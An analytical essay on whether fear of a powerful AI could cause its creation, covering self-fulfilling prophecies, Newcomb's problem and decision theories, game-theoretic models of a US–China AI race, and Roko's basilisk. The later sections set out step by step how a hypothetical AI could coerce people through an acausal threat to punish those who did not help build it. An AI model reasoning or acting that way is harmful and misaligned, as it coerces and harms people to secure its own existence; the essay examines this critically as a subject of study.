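# Does fear of a future AI bring it about? The self-fulfilling prophecy argument and its logic

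## What the argument says, and the ideas it rests on

The self-fulfilling prophecy argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that fear of a powerful future AI will lead people to bring it into existence. It draws on sociology, which has long studied self-fulfilling prophecies, and on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose. The best-known version is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In it, a future AI punishes people who knew that it might exist and did not help to create it.

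Written out, the claim has four steps:

1. People expect that a powerful AI will exist.
2. They fear it.
3. The fear makes them build it, or help others to build it.
4. The AI exists.

We can call this sequence the loop, since step 4 makes the expectation in step 1 come true. Steps 1 and 2 are easy to accept, at least for some people. Step 3 is harder to accept, because people more often avoid what they fear or try to stop it.

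The simplest way to connect the steps is through ordinary causes. A government fears that a rival state will build the AI first, so it starts its own programme, which succeeds. The steps can also be connected by an acausal threat, which nobody sends. People work out that the AI, once it exists, would punish those who had refused to help, so they help in order to escape punishment. The AI does not exist yet and cannot threaten them, but their own prediction of what it would do has the same effect as a threat. The most radical proposal is backward causation, in which an effect comes before its cause. The AI's existence in step 4 would then be one of the causes of the expectation in step 1. A closely related idea is the philosopher Nick Land's notion of hyperstition, a fiction that makes itself real by circulating.

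These are separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. For example, even many arms races between governments would not show that a machine can threaten people before anyone has built it.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The sociologist Robert Merton defined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and comes true because people who believe it change their behaviour.

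Merton illustrates the idea with an invented bank run. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, and much of its assets can easily be turned into cash. One Wednesday, depositors who have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent start queuing to withdraw their savings. The growing queues draw more anxious depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. None of the depositors wanted the bank to fail, but their withdrawals, each prudent given the rumour, caused it to.

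The loop would need that last feature, with fear pushing people to protect themselves in a way that adds to the danger. Another of Merton's examples is closer to the AI case. Two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it.

Merton held that this pattern is peculiar to human affairs. Astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit, but a prediction about a bank can change what happens to the bank. A future AI is like the bank in this respect because people would have to build it, so a prophecy about it could fulfil itself, though it need not. In a footnote, Merton also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which the prediction changes people's behaviour so that it fails. This is now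 more often called a self-defeating prophecy. Fear of a future AI would be an example if it led governments to forbid the AI's construction, and it would begin with the same two steps as the loop.

A self-fulfilling prophecy must start as a false belief. Merton insisted that the bank in his example would have survived for many years without the rumour. Afterwards, the people who spread the rumour will wrongly cite the collapse as proof that they were right all along. For AI, the condition means that the AI must not have been coming anyway. If companies would have built it for profit whether or not anyone was afraid, the expectation was correct from the start, and the fear doesn't explain why the AI exists.

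But it is hard to say whether "a powerful AI will exist" was false in, say, 2010. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) discusses a similar difficulty in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, there may be no good answer to whether it was peaceable before the attack. Biggs therefore requires only that the belief be "false or arbitrary", and tests this by asking whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had believed something else and held back. For the loop, the corresponding question is whether the AI would still have come to exist if people had not feared it. This seems to be the better form of Merton's condition, because one can at least look for evidence on it.

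Biggs adds a requirement that Merton left implicit. At least some of the people involved must mistakenly think their belief merely reflects the facts. Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the custom as a self-fulfilling prophecy. On this stricter definition, a laboratory director who says "we are building it only because everyone is afraid that someone else will" is not caught in a self-fulfilling prophecy either, since the director understands the mechanism. The loop does not need the stricter definition, only a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it, whether or not they understand their own part.

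### Newcomb's problem

Unlike a bank run, a threat that works through prediction calls for a special theory of rational choice. The AI can punish people only after they have helped or refused, when punishment cannot change what they did. It therefore seems to have no reason to punish anyone, and if it has none, people seem to have no reason to fear it. Philosophers have studied the same tension for decades in a simpler setting, Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick with bringing the problem to philosophers' attention.

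Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state it with a definite figure for the predictor's accuracy. An agent stands before two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, which she can see. The sealed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the sealed box alone, or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice: if the forecast was that she would take only the sealed box, the predictor put the million in it, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone away. The possible results are these:

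| | Forecast: sealed box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the sealed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she treats her choice as evidence about the forecast. If she takes only the sealed box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, so the choice is worth on average

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

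If she takes both, there is only a 1% chance that the million is there, and the choice is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Taking one box looks far better when the predictor is right 99% of the time. With these sums of money, it still has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

Now suppose she reasons about what is already in the boxes instead. Nothing she does now will change whether the million is in the sealed box. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, so she gains $1,000 either way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the sealed box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would signal "take both" whatever she saw. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her, and it is hard to see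 why she should do anything else.

This second kind of reasoning, which favors an option because it is better in every possible state of the world, is called dominance reasoning. It can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states of the world are independent of the act, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "independent" means here. The agent's choice has no causal influence on what is in the boxes, but it is excellent evidence about it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes each camp as accusing the other of something like the student's mistake.

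### Three theories of rational choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose effects are best. Let *q* be the probability that the million is in the sealed box. Since the choice cannot affect *q*, taking only the sealed box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the theory in 1978, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. A common objection is that people who take one box end up richer than people who take both. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that people who took one box are richer because they had better options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers, but not because they fly business class. As the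 Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, causal theorists can concede that before the prediction it may be rational to become the sort of person who takes one box, because the change then affects what the predictor will do. Similarly, a threatener may have good reason to become an agent that carries out its threats, but no reason left to carry one out when the time comes.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that one is about to take only the sealed box is very good news, so a follower of EDT takes only that box and expects $990,000. The standard objection is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of those who have it, cancer; people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent,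 and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing for her health. Some evidential theorists reply that the agent can already feel her craving, and once she has taken that into account, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent who follows this repaired version of EDT smokes, but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who adopted EDT to get the million dollars would then lose their reason for adopting it.

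Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule that one should choose as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it as the successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT). They compare the idea to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both display 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor has something like a second calculator, a model of how the agent decides, so the agent should not imagine taking both boxes while the model has her taking one. She therefore takes only the sealed box. The lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so in the medical case she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider FDT's main advantage to be that a single rule gets the better outcome in both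 problems, and they claim that its followers also resist blackmail. But FDT requires accepting an unusual kind of dependence. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe it as a relative of CDT in which the agent evaluates whole decision rules instead of single acts, and in which causation is logical instead of physical. The calculator analogy will not persuade someone who thinks that only physical causation matters to choice.

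None of these theories involves backward causation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studies the agent and fills the box, and then the agent chooses. A follower of FDT takes one box because the forecast and the choice come from the same reasoning. People who discuss the loop sometimes mistakenly infer from "the AI's later choice matters to what we do now" that "the future is causing the present".

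Philosophers remain divided on whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 31% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards two, and 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same poll, reports that 73% of decision theorists favour two boxes and 21% favour one. That group has only 48 people, and it is possible to favour two boxes without accepting CDT. Still, an argument about AI that needs the one-box answer starts from a premise that most specialists in that sample reject.

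### Coherent, valid and sound

Disputes about the loop often confuse coherence, validity and soundness, which logicians distinguish. A story is coherent if it contains no contradiction. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

Merton's bank run is coherent, but so is a story in which the depositors hear the same rumour and leave their money in the bank. Showing that the self-fulfilling loop is coherent therefore shows only that it could happen.

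To ask about validity one needs an argument with premises. Here is one:

- Many people expect a powerful AI and fear it.
- Their fear leads enough of them to help build one.
- If enough people help to build a powerful AI, it will exist.
- Therefore a powerful AI will exist.

This argument is valid, but small changes can make it invalid. Weakening the second premise to "fear leads *some* people to help" makes it much easier to defend, but the conclusion no longer follows, because some may not be enough. Even if all the premises are true, they don't support the stronger conclusion that the AI would not have existed without the fear, since other people might have built it anyway, out of curiosity or for money. That conclusion needs a further premise that too few people would have helped without the fear, which is the counterfactual that Biggs's version of Merton's condition requires. The argument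 also gives nobody a reason to help. "It will exist" is a forecast, and getting from there to "I should help to build it" takes a further premise about what happens to those who do not help, and a rule of choice such as CDT, EDT or FDT.

Whether the argument is sound depends mostly on the second premise, which logic cannot settle. In the version that works through ordinary causes, the premise is a claim about how frightened people and governments behave, which can be checked against the historical record. In the version with a predicted threat, it depends on what a rational AI would do once it existed and how well people living earlier could foresee that. Anyone who argues that the future acts on the past must first show that the idea is coherent, because a story in which an AI causes its own creation may contradict itself.

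## The view that fear creates the AI by ordinary causes

On the simplest reading of the loop, causes come before their effects. Suppose that in 2026 some officials come to believe that a powerful AI is on its way. They pay for data centres in 2027, and researchers use these to build an AI that starts running in 2035. The officials' belief was about the AI of 2035, but that AI did not cause it. If the project had collapsed in 2034, they would still have held the belief and spent the money. Similarly, people buy fire insurance because they think their house might burn down, whether or not it ever does.

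This reading requires few assumptions. The officials can follow causal decision theory, and they don't have to imagine that anyone will punish them. There are also precedents, such as Merton's two nations that arm because they expect war. But defenders of this view have to explain why people who fear a powerful AI would build one. The usual explanation is that they are more afraid of someone else having it.

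### "Someone will build it, so it had better be us"

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who rejects the argument, states it as "if we don't build it, then they will". "They" can be a rival company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a rival state, which in practice usually means China. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Somebody will build a powerful AI whether or not we do.
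- The result will be better if we are the ones who build it.
- Our joining in will not make the result much worse, for example by hurrying everyone else.
- Therefore we should build it.

People rarely state the premise about hurrying everyone else, but the argument fails without it.

A laboratory could think each of its rivals almost certainly harmless and still expect someone to build the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. If, for illustration, each programme had an independent 1% chance of pressing ahead regardless of the danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99⁷², or just over a half.

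However, it matters why the others would press ahead, even though the argument sounds the same either way. If all 72 programmes would do so only because each expects another to, then "somebody will build it" is true only as long as they believe it, and the belief creates the danger. If even one of them wants AGI for its own reasons and can build it, the claim is true whatever the other 71 believe.

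Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known defence of the claim that the result will be better "if it is us". He argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China, partly because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make the AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory, and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They also argue that joining the race does harm, because a race leaves everyone less time for safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to do that research together.

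Versions of the argument are common in American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators of both parties at a May 2025 hearing. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". President Trump's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson (2026) criticise in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, is titled "Winning the Race". Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, so these statements are not necessarily calls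 to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early in treating talk of an AI race as a danger in itself. They assessed the risks of this narrative alongside those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Later critics use Merton's phrase. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Palladium, 2024) says that American rhetoric and lobbying about China "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". Leicht (2025), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, objects to treating AI's move into the domain of national security as inevitable.

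The process Rendall and colleagues describe closely fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, though they don't rely on the phrase. They think China is not now racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the American narrative takes hold. As evidence that no such race is under way, they note that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, that China isn't obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted the narrative almost entirely by themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a version of this view in which the existing AGI race is mainly between American companies.

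This evidence has some weight, but it is mostly about what China says and does in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* concedes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. Some of the people who warn about China stand to profit, but that doesn't settle much, because interested parties can be right. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to figures such as Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Even if China isn't racing, it might start for reasons unrelated to American talk.

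### Beliefs that match their own effects

Let *q* be the chance that everyone gives to the AI's being built by some date. Let *f*(*q*) be the chance that somebody actually builds it, given that everyone holds that belief. The function *f* therefore describes how people react to the forecast. A shared belief is self-consistent if

*q* = *f*(*q*),

that is, if people's reactions to the belief leave the AI exactly as likely as they thought. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of *f*.

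Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of somebody building the AI depends on *q*, the probability people assign to its being built. If *q* is below 0.4, hardly anyone funds the AI, and the chance is 0.05. If *q* is 0.4 or higher, governments and investors fear being left behind and fund it heavily, and the chance is 0.9. Only two beliefs are self-consistent. If everyone believes 0.9, the funding makes the chance 0.9, and if everyone believes 0.05, the lack of funding keeps it at 0.05. By contrast, if everyone believed 0.6, the true chance would be 0.9, and if everyone believed 0.3, it would be 0.05.

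So the same loop makes both "the AI will almost certainly come" and "the AI will almost certainly not come" self-fulfilling. Someone who cites the loop as proof that the AI is coming has left out the second prophecy. Which outcome occurs depends on where people's beliefs started, which the equation doesn't specify.

By contrast, *f*(*q*) could be 0.9 for every *q* because companies expect to make money from the AI and will build it whatever anyone forecasts. A shared belief of 0.9 is self-consistent here too, but it is accurate without helping to bring the AI about. Changing the belief from 0.9 to 0.05 would have cut the chance of the AI by 0.85 in the earlier case, but would change nothing here. This is a numerical version of the counterfactual that Biggs asks about. An observer who sees only that people expected the AI and that somebody then built it can't tell which case she is in.

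Fear can also make the AI less likely. Let *f*(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.8*q*, so that the more people expect the AI, the more they do to prevent it. The chance is 0.9 if nobody expects it, but falls to 0.1 if everyone is certain of it, because they take strong precautions. Setting *q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q* gives 1.8*q* = 0.9, so the only self-consistent belief is *q* = 0.5. An alarming forecast of 0.9 would bring the chance down to 0.18, and a reassuring forecast of 0.1 would let it rise to 0.82. If people kept replacing their belief with the chance it had just produced, they would go from 0.9 to 0.18, then to 0.76, then to 0.30, alternating above and below 0.5 but getting closer to it.

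In this last example, the belief 0.5 is self-consistent but not self-fulfilling, since it lowers the chance of the AI from 0.9 to 0.5. Self-consistency only means that a belief and its effects agree. For a prophecy to fulfil itself, *f* has to rise with *q*, so that believing in the AI makes it more likely.

The general result behind these examples dates from 1954, when Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast if voters change their minds on reading it, either to join the winner or to help the underdog. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) addressed the similar problem of public predictions about prices. An accurate public forecast exists as long as people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. For a single probability, *f*(*q*) must be at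 least 0 when *q* = 0 and at most 1 when *q* = 1. A continuous curve that starts on or above the line *f*(*q*) = *q* and ends on or below it must meet the line somewhere. Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers more complicated cases.

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there can be several, in which case a forecaster whom everyone believes can in effect choose which one comes true. If reactions jump, there may be none. Suppose governments ban the AI as soon as *q* reaches 0.4, so the chance is 0.9 when *q* is below 0.4 and 0.05 otherwise. Then any forecast that everyone believes is wrong. A forecast of 0.9 triggers the ban, which lowers the chance to 0.05, while a forecast of 0.05 leads to no ban, so the chance is 0.9. Neither the equation nor the theorem shows whether a self-consistent belief is also reasonable.

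### A race between two countries

The numbers above rest on the assumption that people rush in when they expect the AI. A small game shows when they would have reason to. Two countries each decide whether to race for a powerful AI or hold back, without knowing the other's decision. The entries give the payoffs for one country, called "we", and the rival's payoffs mirror ours.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
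|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for both countries is that neither races, because racing is dangerous and expensive. The worst is to hold back while the rival gets the AI. Let *p* be the probability, in our view, that the rival races. Racing is then worth

2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*,

and holding back is worth

0 × *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*.

Racing is better when 3 − *p* > 4 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is more than one-third. If we think the rival is 20% likely to race, we expect 2.8 from racing and 3.2 from holding back, so we hold back. At 50%, we expect 2.5 from racing and 2 from holding back, so we race. The AI and our aims are the same in both cases, and we race in the second only because we are more suspicious of the rival.

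The rival reasons in the same way, so this game has the same structure as the example with two self-consistent beliefs. If both countries are confident that the other will hold back, both do, and their beliefs prove correct. If both expect a race, they race, and each gets 2 instead of 4. (At exactly one-third a country is indifferent, but any small change in suspicion leads it to race or hold back.) Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

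A story about an AI race can start one even if nobody in either capital thinks the other side wants to race. Suppose we know that the rival would much rather hold back, but we think it has been listening to our politicians and is now more than one-third sure that we will race. Then we should expect it to race, so we should race too.

The worse it would be to lose, the less suspicion it takes for a country to abandon restraint. If holding back alone is worth −5 instead of 0, the threshold falls from one-third to one-eighth. The countries still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, but they now need to be almost 90% sure of each other to hold back.

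Suppose instead that holding back alone is worth 0 again, but racing alone is worth 5 rather than 3, because the winner gets to dominate the loser. If the rival holds back, we get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so there is no threshold, and we would race even against a rival we trusted completely. This is the prisoner's dilemma. As before, both countries would be better off if neither raced, but suspicion isn't why they race, so neither reassuring nor alarming speeches would change what they do.

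### Whether "self-fulfilling" is the right word for an AI race

"They will race, so we must" is a self-fulfilling prophecy in a trust dilemma, where each side races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma the forecast is correct, but it doesn't cause the race, because each side would race whatever it expected the other to do. Writers who say that race rhetoric creates the race are therefore assuming something like a trust dilemma, whether or not they say so, and showing that China is not racing today is not enough to support their claim.

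Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give a condition for telling the two games apart. Let *A* be the payoff for building AGI first and *B* the payoff for coming second. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as an AI that nobody can control or a war. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does still has some chance *x*, below one-half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

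(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

which says that the expected gain from pulling ahead of a cautious rival is greater than the danger. If the danger is greater, the game has two stable outcomes, as in the trust dilemma.

With invented figures of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the left-hand side is 2.4. A danger of 1 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A danger of 4 makes it a trust dilemma, in which a country should accelerate only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to accelerate. A danger of 8 raises that threshold to 70%. So in this model, only fear of the rival pushes countries towards building the AI, while fear of the AI itself makes them less willing to race. The loop's description of people who "fear it" combines these two fears.

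*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar model to argue that the danger is already great enough. Let winning the race with an AI under control be worth 1, losing control of it −9, and a world in which nobody builds it 0. If the chance of losing control is *d*, building alone is worth (1 − *d*) − 9*d* = 1 − 10*d*, which is negative once *d* exceeds 10%. Above that threshold, a country that trusted its rival not to build would hold back too. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. But the result depends heavily on the ratio of 9 to 1. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, and a commenter on the essay objected that some people may value winning that highly, for instance because they expect a friendly superintelligence to save them from ageing and death.

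Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who want to race and reach a similar conclusion. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and its makers risk losing control of something that could defeat a superpower. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman add that a treaty could work even if inspections were "far from perfect", because restraint is so much better for everyone than a race.

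This last step seems too optimistic. A state has to consider how much worse a race is than mutual restraint, but also what happens if it holds back and the rival cheats. In the game above, making that outcome worse raised the confidence each country needed that the other would hold back from two-thirds to seven-eighths, although the payoffs for mutual restraint and racing stayed the same. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not. It regards either outcome as the worst possible, so it builds. It would have held back only if it had put the chance of China building it below 10%. A race of this kind is certainly self-fulfilling, but it takes very little suspicion to start one.

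Other writers describe motives that could drive a race even without suspicion. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the United States and China are investing in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. A country with that motive might well race against a rival it trusted. Aschenbrenner mentions both motives, the incentive to get ahead and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes fear, saying that both governments understand the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. If that is right, the two governments are in a trust dilemma with a very low threshold, and better information about each other could in principle help them escape it.

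Nobody can observe the payoffs directly, and the leaders who matter may not agree about them. On balance, it seems reasonable to call a race to superintelligence "self-fulfilling" if the governments in it take the danger seriously, but not if they don't. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, though, countries race only if they believe there is something to win. A government that had never thought of AI as decisive might come to think so because its rival keeps saying it. Its fear of the rival would still make no difference to its choice, but the prophecy that AI will decide who dominates the world would have helped to start the race.

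Fear of an AI race can cause the race without determining whether the AI gets built. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will develop AGI whatever they choose, so in their model fear affects how dangerously it arrives and who gets it, but not whether it arrives. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds, so fear can determine whether the AI exists at all. The self-fulfilling loop requires the AI's existence to depend on the two sides' choices, as it does in this second model.

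## The view that a future AI can bring itself about by threat

In Roko's basilisk, people help to build an AI because they are afraid of it. If that worked, it would explain how fear of an AI could help bring it about. Racing doesn't explain this, because people in a race build AI out of fear of a rival, and fear of the AI itself only slows the building down.

### Roko's argument step by step

Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010 under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was addressing people who gave money to reduce existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Many of them hoped that a benevolent superintelligence would remove those dangers. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want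 if their moral views had kept improving. According to LessWrong's wiki, Roko was using Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory to attack CEV.

His reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A benevolent superintelligence could prevent an enormous amount of death and suffering, so it would want to exist as soon as possible.
2. Donations to reduce existential risk make such an AI more likely, or bring it about sooner.
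3. The AI could commit itself to punishing people who knew about the risks and did not give all they could.
4. Some people living before the AI can work out that it would do this.
5. Those people have a reason to give more, in order to escape punishment.
6. The AI therefore gets more of what it wants by being an AI of this sort, so it has a reason to be one.
7. So people who know about the risks and do not give all they can should expect punishment if the AI comes to exist.

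Roko used "all they could" to mean 100% of their disposable income. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, more than 150,000 people die every day that the AI does not exist. If a threat made the AI arrive a day earlier, a utilitarian AI would weigh all those lives against the suffering of the donors it punished. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

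The third step relies on an unusual kind of commitment. An ordinary threatener commits before the victim chooses, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The AI arrives too late to do this, so its "commitment" can only mean that it is the kind of agent that would punish the donors, and that people could tell this in advance. Roko therefore needed a theory like TDT.

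If the AI arrived after a donor's death, it could punish only a simulation of her. The threat would then motivate her only if she regarded the simulation as herself, or at least cared what happened to it.

### Why hearing the argument might put someone at risk

The AI would gain nothing by punishing people who had no idea that it might exist, since no threat could have changed what they did. Someone who has read Roko's post no longer has that protection. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they would be better able to simulate its reasoning in their heads. Because reading the argument supposedly puts people in danger, it became known as Roko's basilisk, after a 1988 story by David Langford in which a "basilisk" is an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

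In Roko's scenario, people who ignored existential risk would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", while the same world would be "a living hell" for perhaps the least generous half of those who had tried to reduce that risk. A donor who gave half her income could lose the money, help create the AI and be punished anyway, so she would have been better off never hearing of the problem. Giving more out of fear might not protect her either. Roko thought the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish" people who reasoned that way, presumably because their fear showed that threats worked on them.

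Popular versions of the argument often treat two dangers as one. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, a humorous retelling, the narrator tells readers that by mentioning the AI she has made it more likely to exist, and "therefore" made their punishment more likely. But hearing about the AI could also make punishment more likely by making the hearer a possible target, even if it didn't make the AI more likely to exist.

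Hearing the argument can put a reader at risk while barely making the AI more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI has a 10% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 2% chance of punishing a given person who heard the argument and did not help. It never punishes people who did not hear it. Hearing the argument then raises the risk for someone who does not help from zero to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. If the post also frightened enough readers into donating to raise the AI's chance of existing to 10.01%, that risk would be 0.1001 × 0.02 = 0.002002. Almost all of the increase comes from becoming a target, and only about a thousandth from the AI being more likely. A reader worried about her own safety has reason to care about the whole 0.002002, but the self-fulfilling loop depends only on the rise from 10% to 10.01%.

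### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's wiki page explains the threat with two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, and they never meet, but she knows his program exactly. It makes him do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she has not.

Suppose that paying costs Alice 10 and gives Bob 10, while punishment costs Alice 100 and costs Bob 1, since it takes some effort. Bob's program is either one that punishes Alice if she has not paid or one that never punishes. The results are:

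| | Bob punishes if unpaid | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice −10, Bob +10 |
| Alice refuses | Alice −100, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Alice reads the program and finds that Bob would punish her for not paying, she pays, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. If she finds that he never punishes, she keeps her money. Bob therefore ends up with 10 if he would punish her and nothing if he wouldn't. When Alice pays, he also doesn't have to spend the 1 on punishing her.

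Bob never sends Alice a message. She acts on her own prediction of him, even when it is wrong. If she mistakes a harmless program for a punishing one, she pays even though Bob would never have hurt her. If she mistakes a punishing program for a harmless one, she refuses, and Bob loses 1 by punishing her and gains nothing. If she reads the program correctly and pays, but an accident then prevents anyone from ever running it, she has still paid. Her payment depends on what she believes about Bob, and in this example her belief comes from a program that already exists when she reads it, so every cause comes before its effect.

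Alice does not have to be certain about the program. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that Bob would punish her, refusing costs her 100*p* on average and paying costs 10, so she pays when *p* is above 10%. Bob does not need a sure victim either. If the chance that Alice gives in is *a*, the punishing program is worth

10*a* − 1(1 − *a*) = 11*a* − 1

to him, which is positive once *a* is above one in eleven. The threat is cheap for Bob because punishment costs him so little compared with what he stands to gain.

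Whether Alice pays depends more on how Bob makes decisions than on these numbers. Suppose Alice has refused and Bob follows causal decision theory. Punishing her now would leave him 1 worse off and could not get him the money, so he doesn't punish her. Alice can see this in his program, so she never pays. Suppose instead that Bob follows timeless decision theory. Alice has, in effect, a copy of his program in her head, so he can treat "punish" as the answer that both he and the copy give, as with the two calculators.

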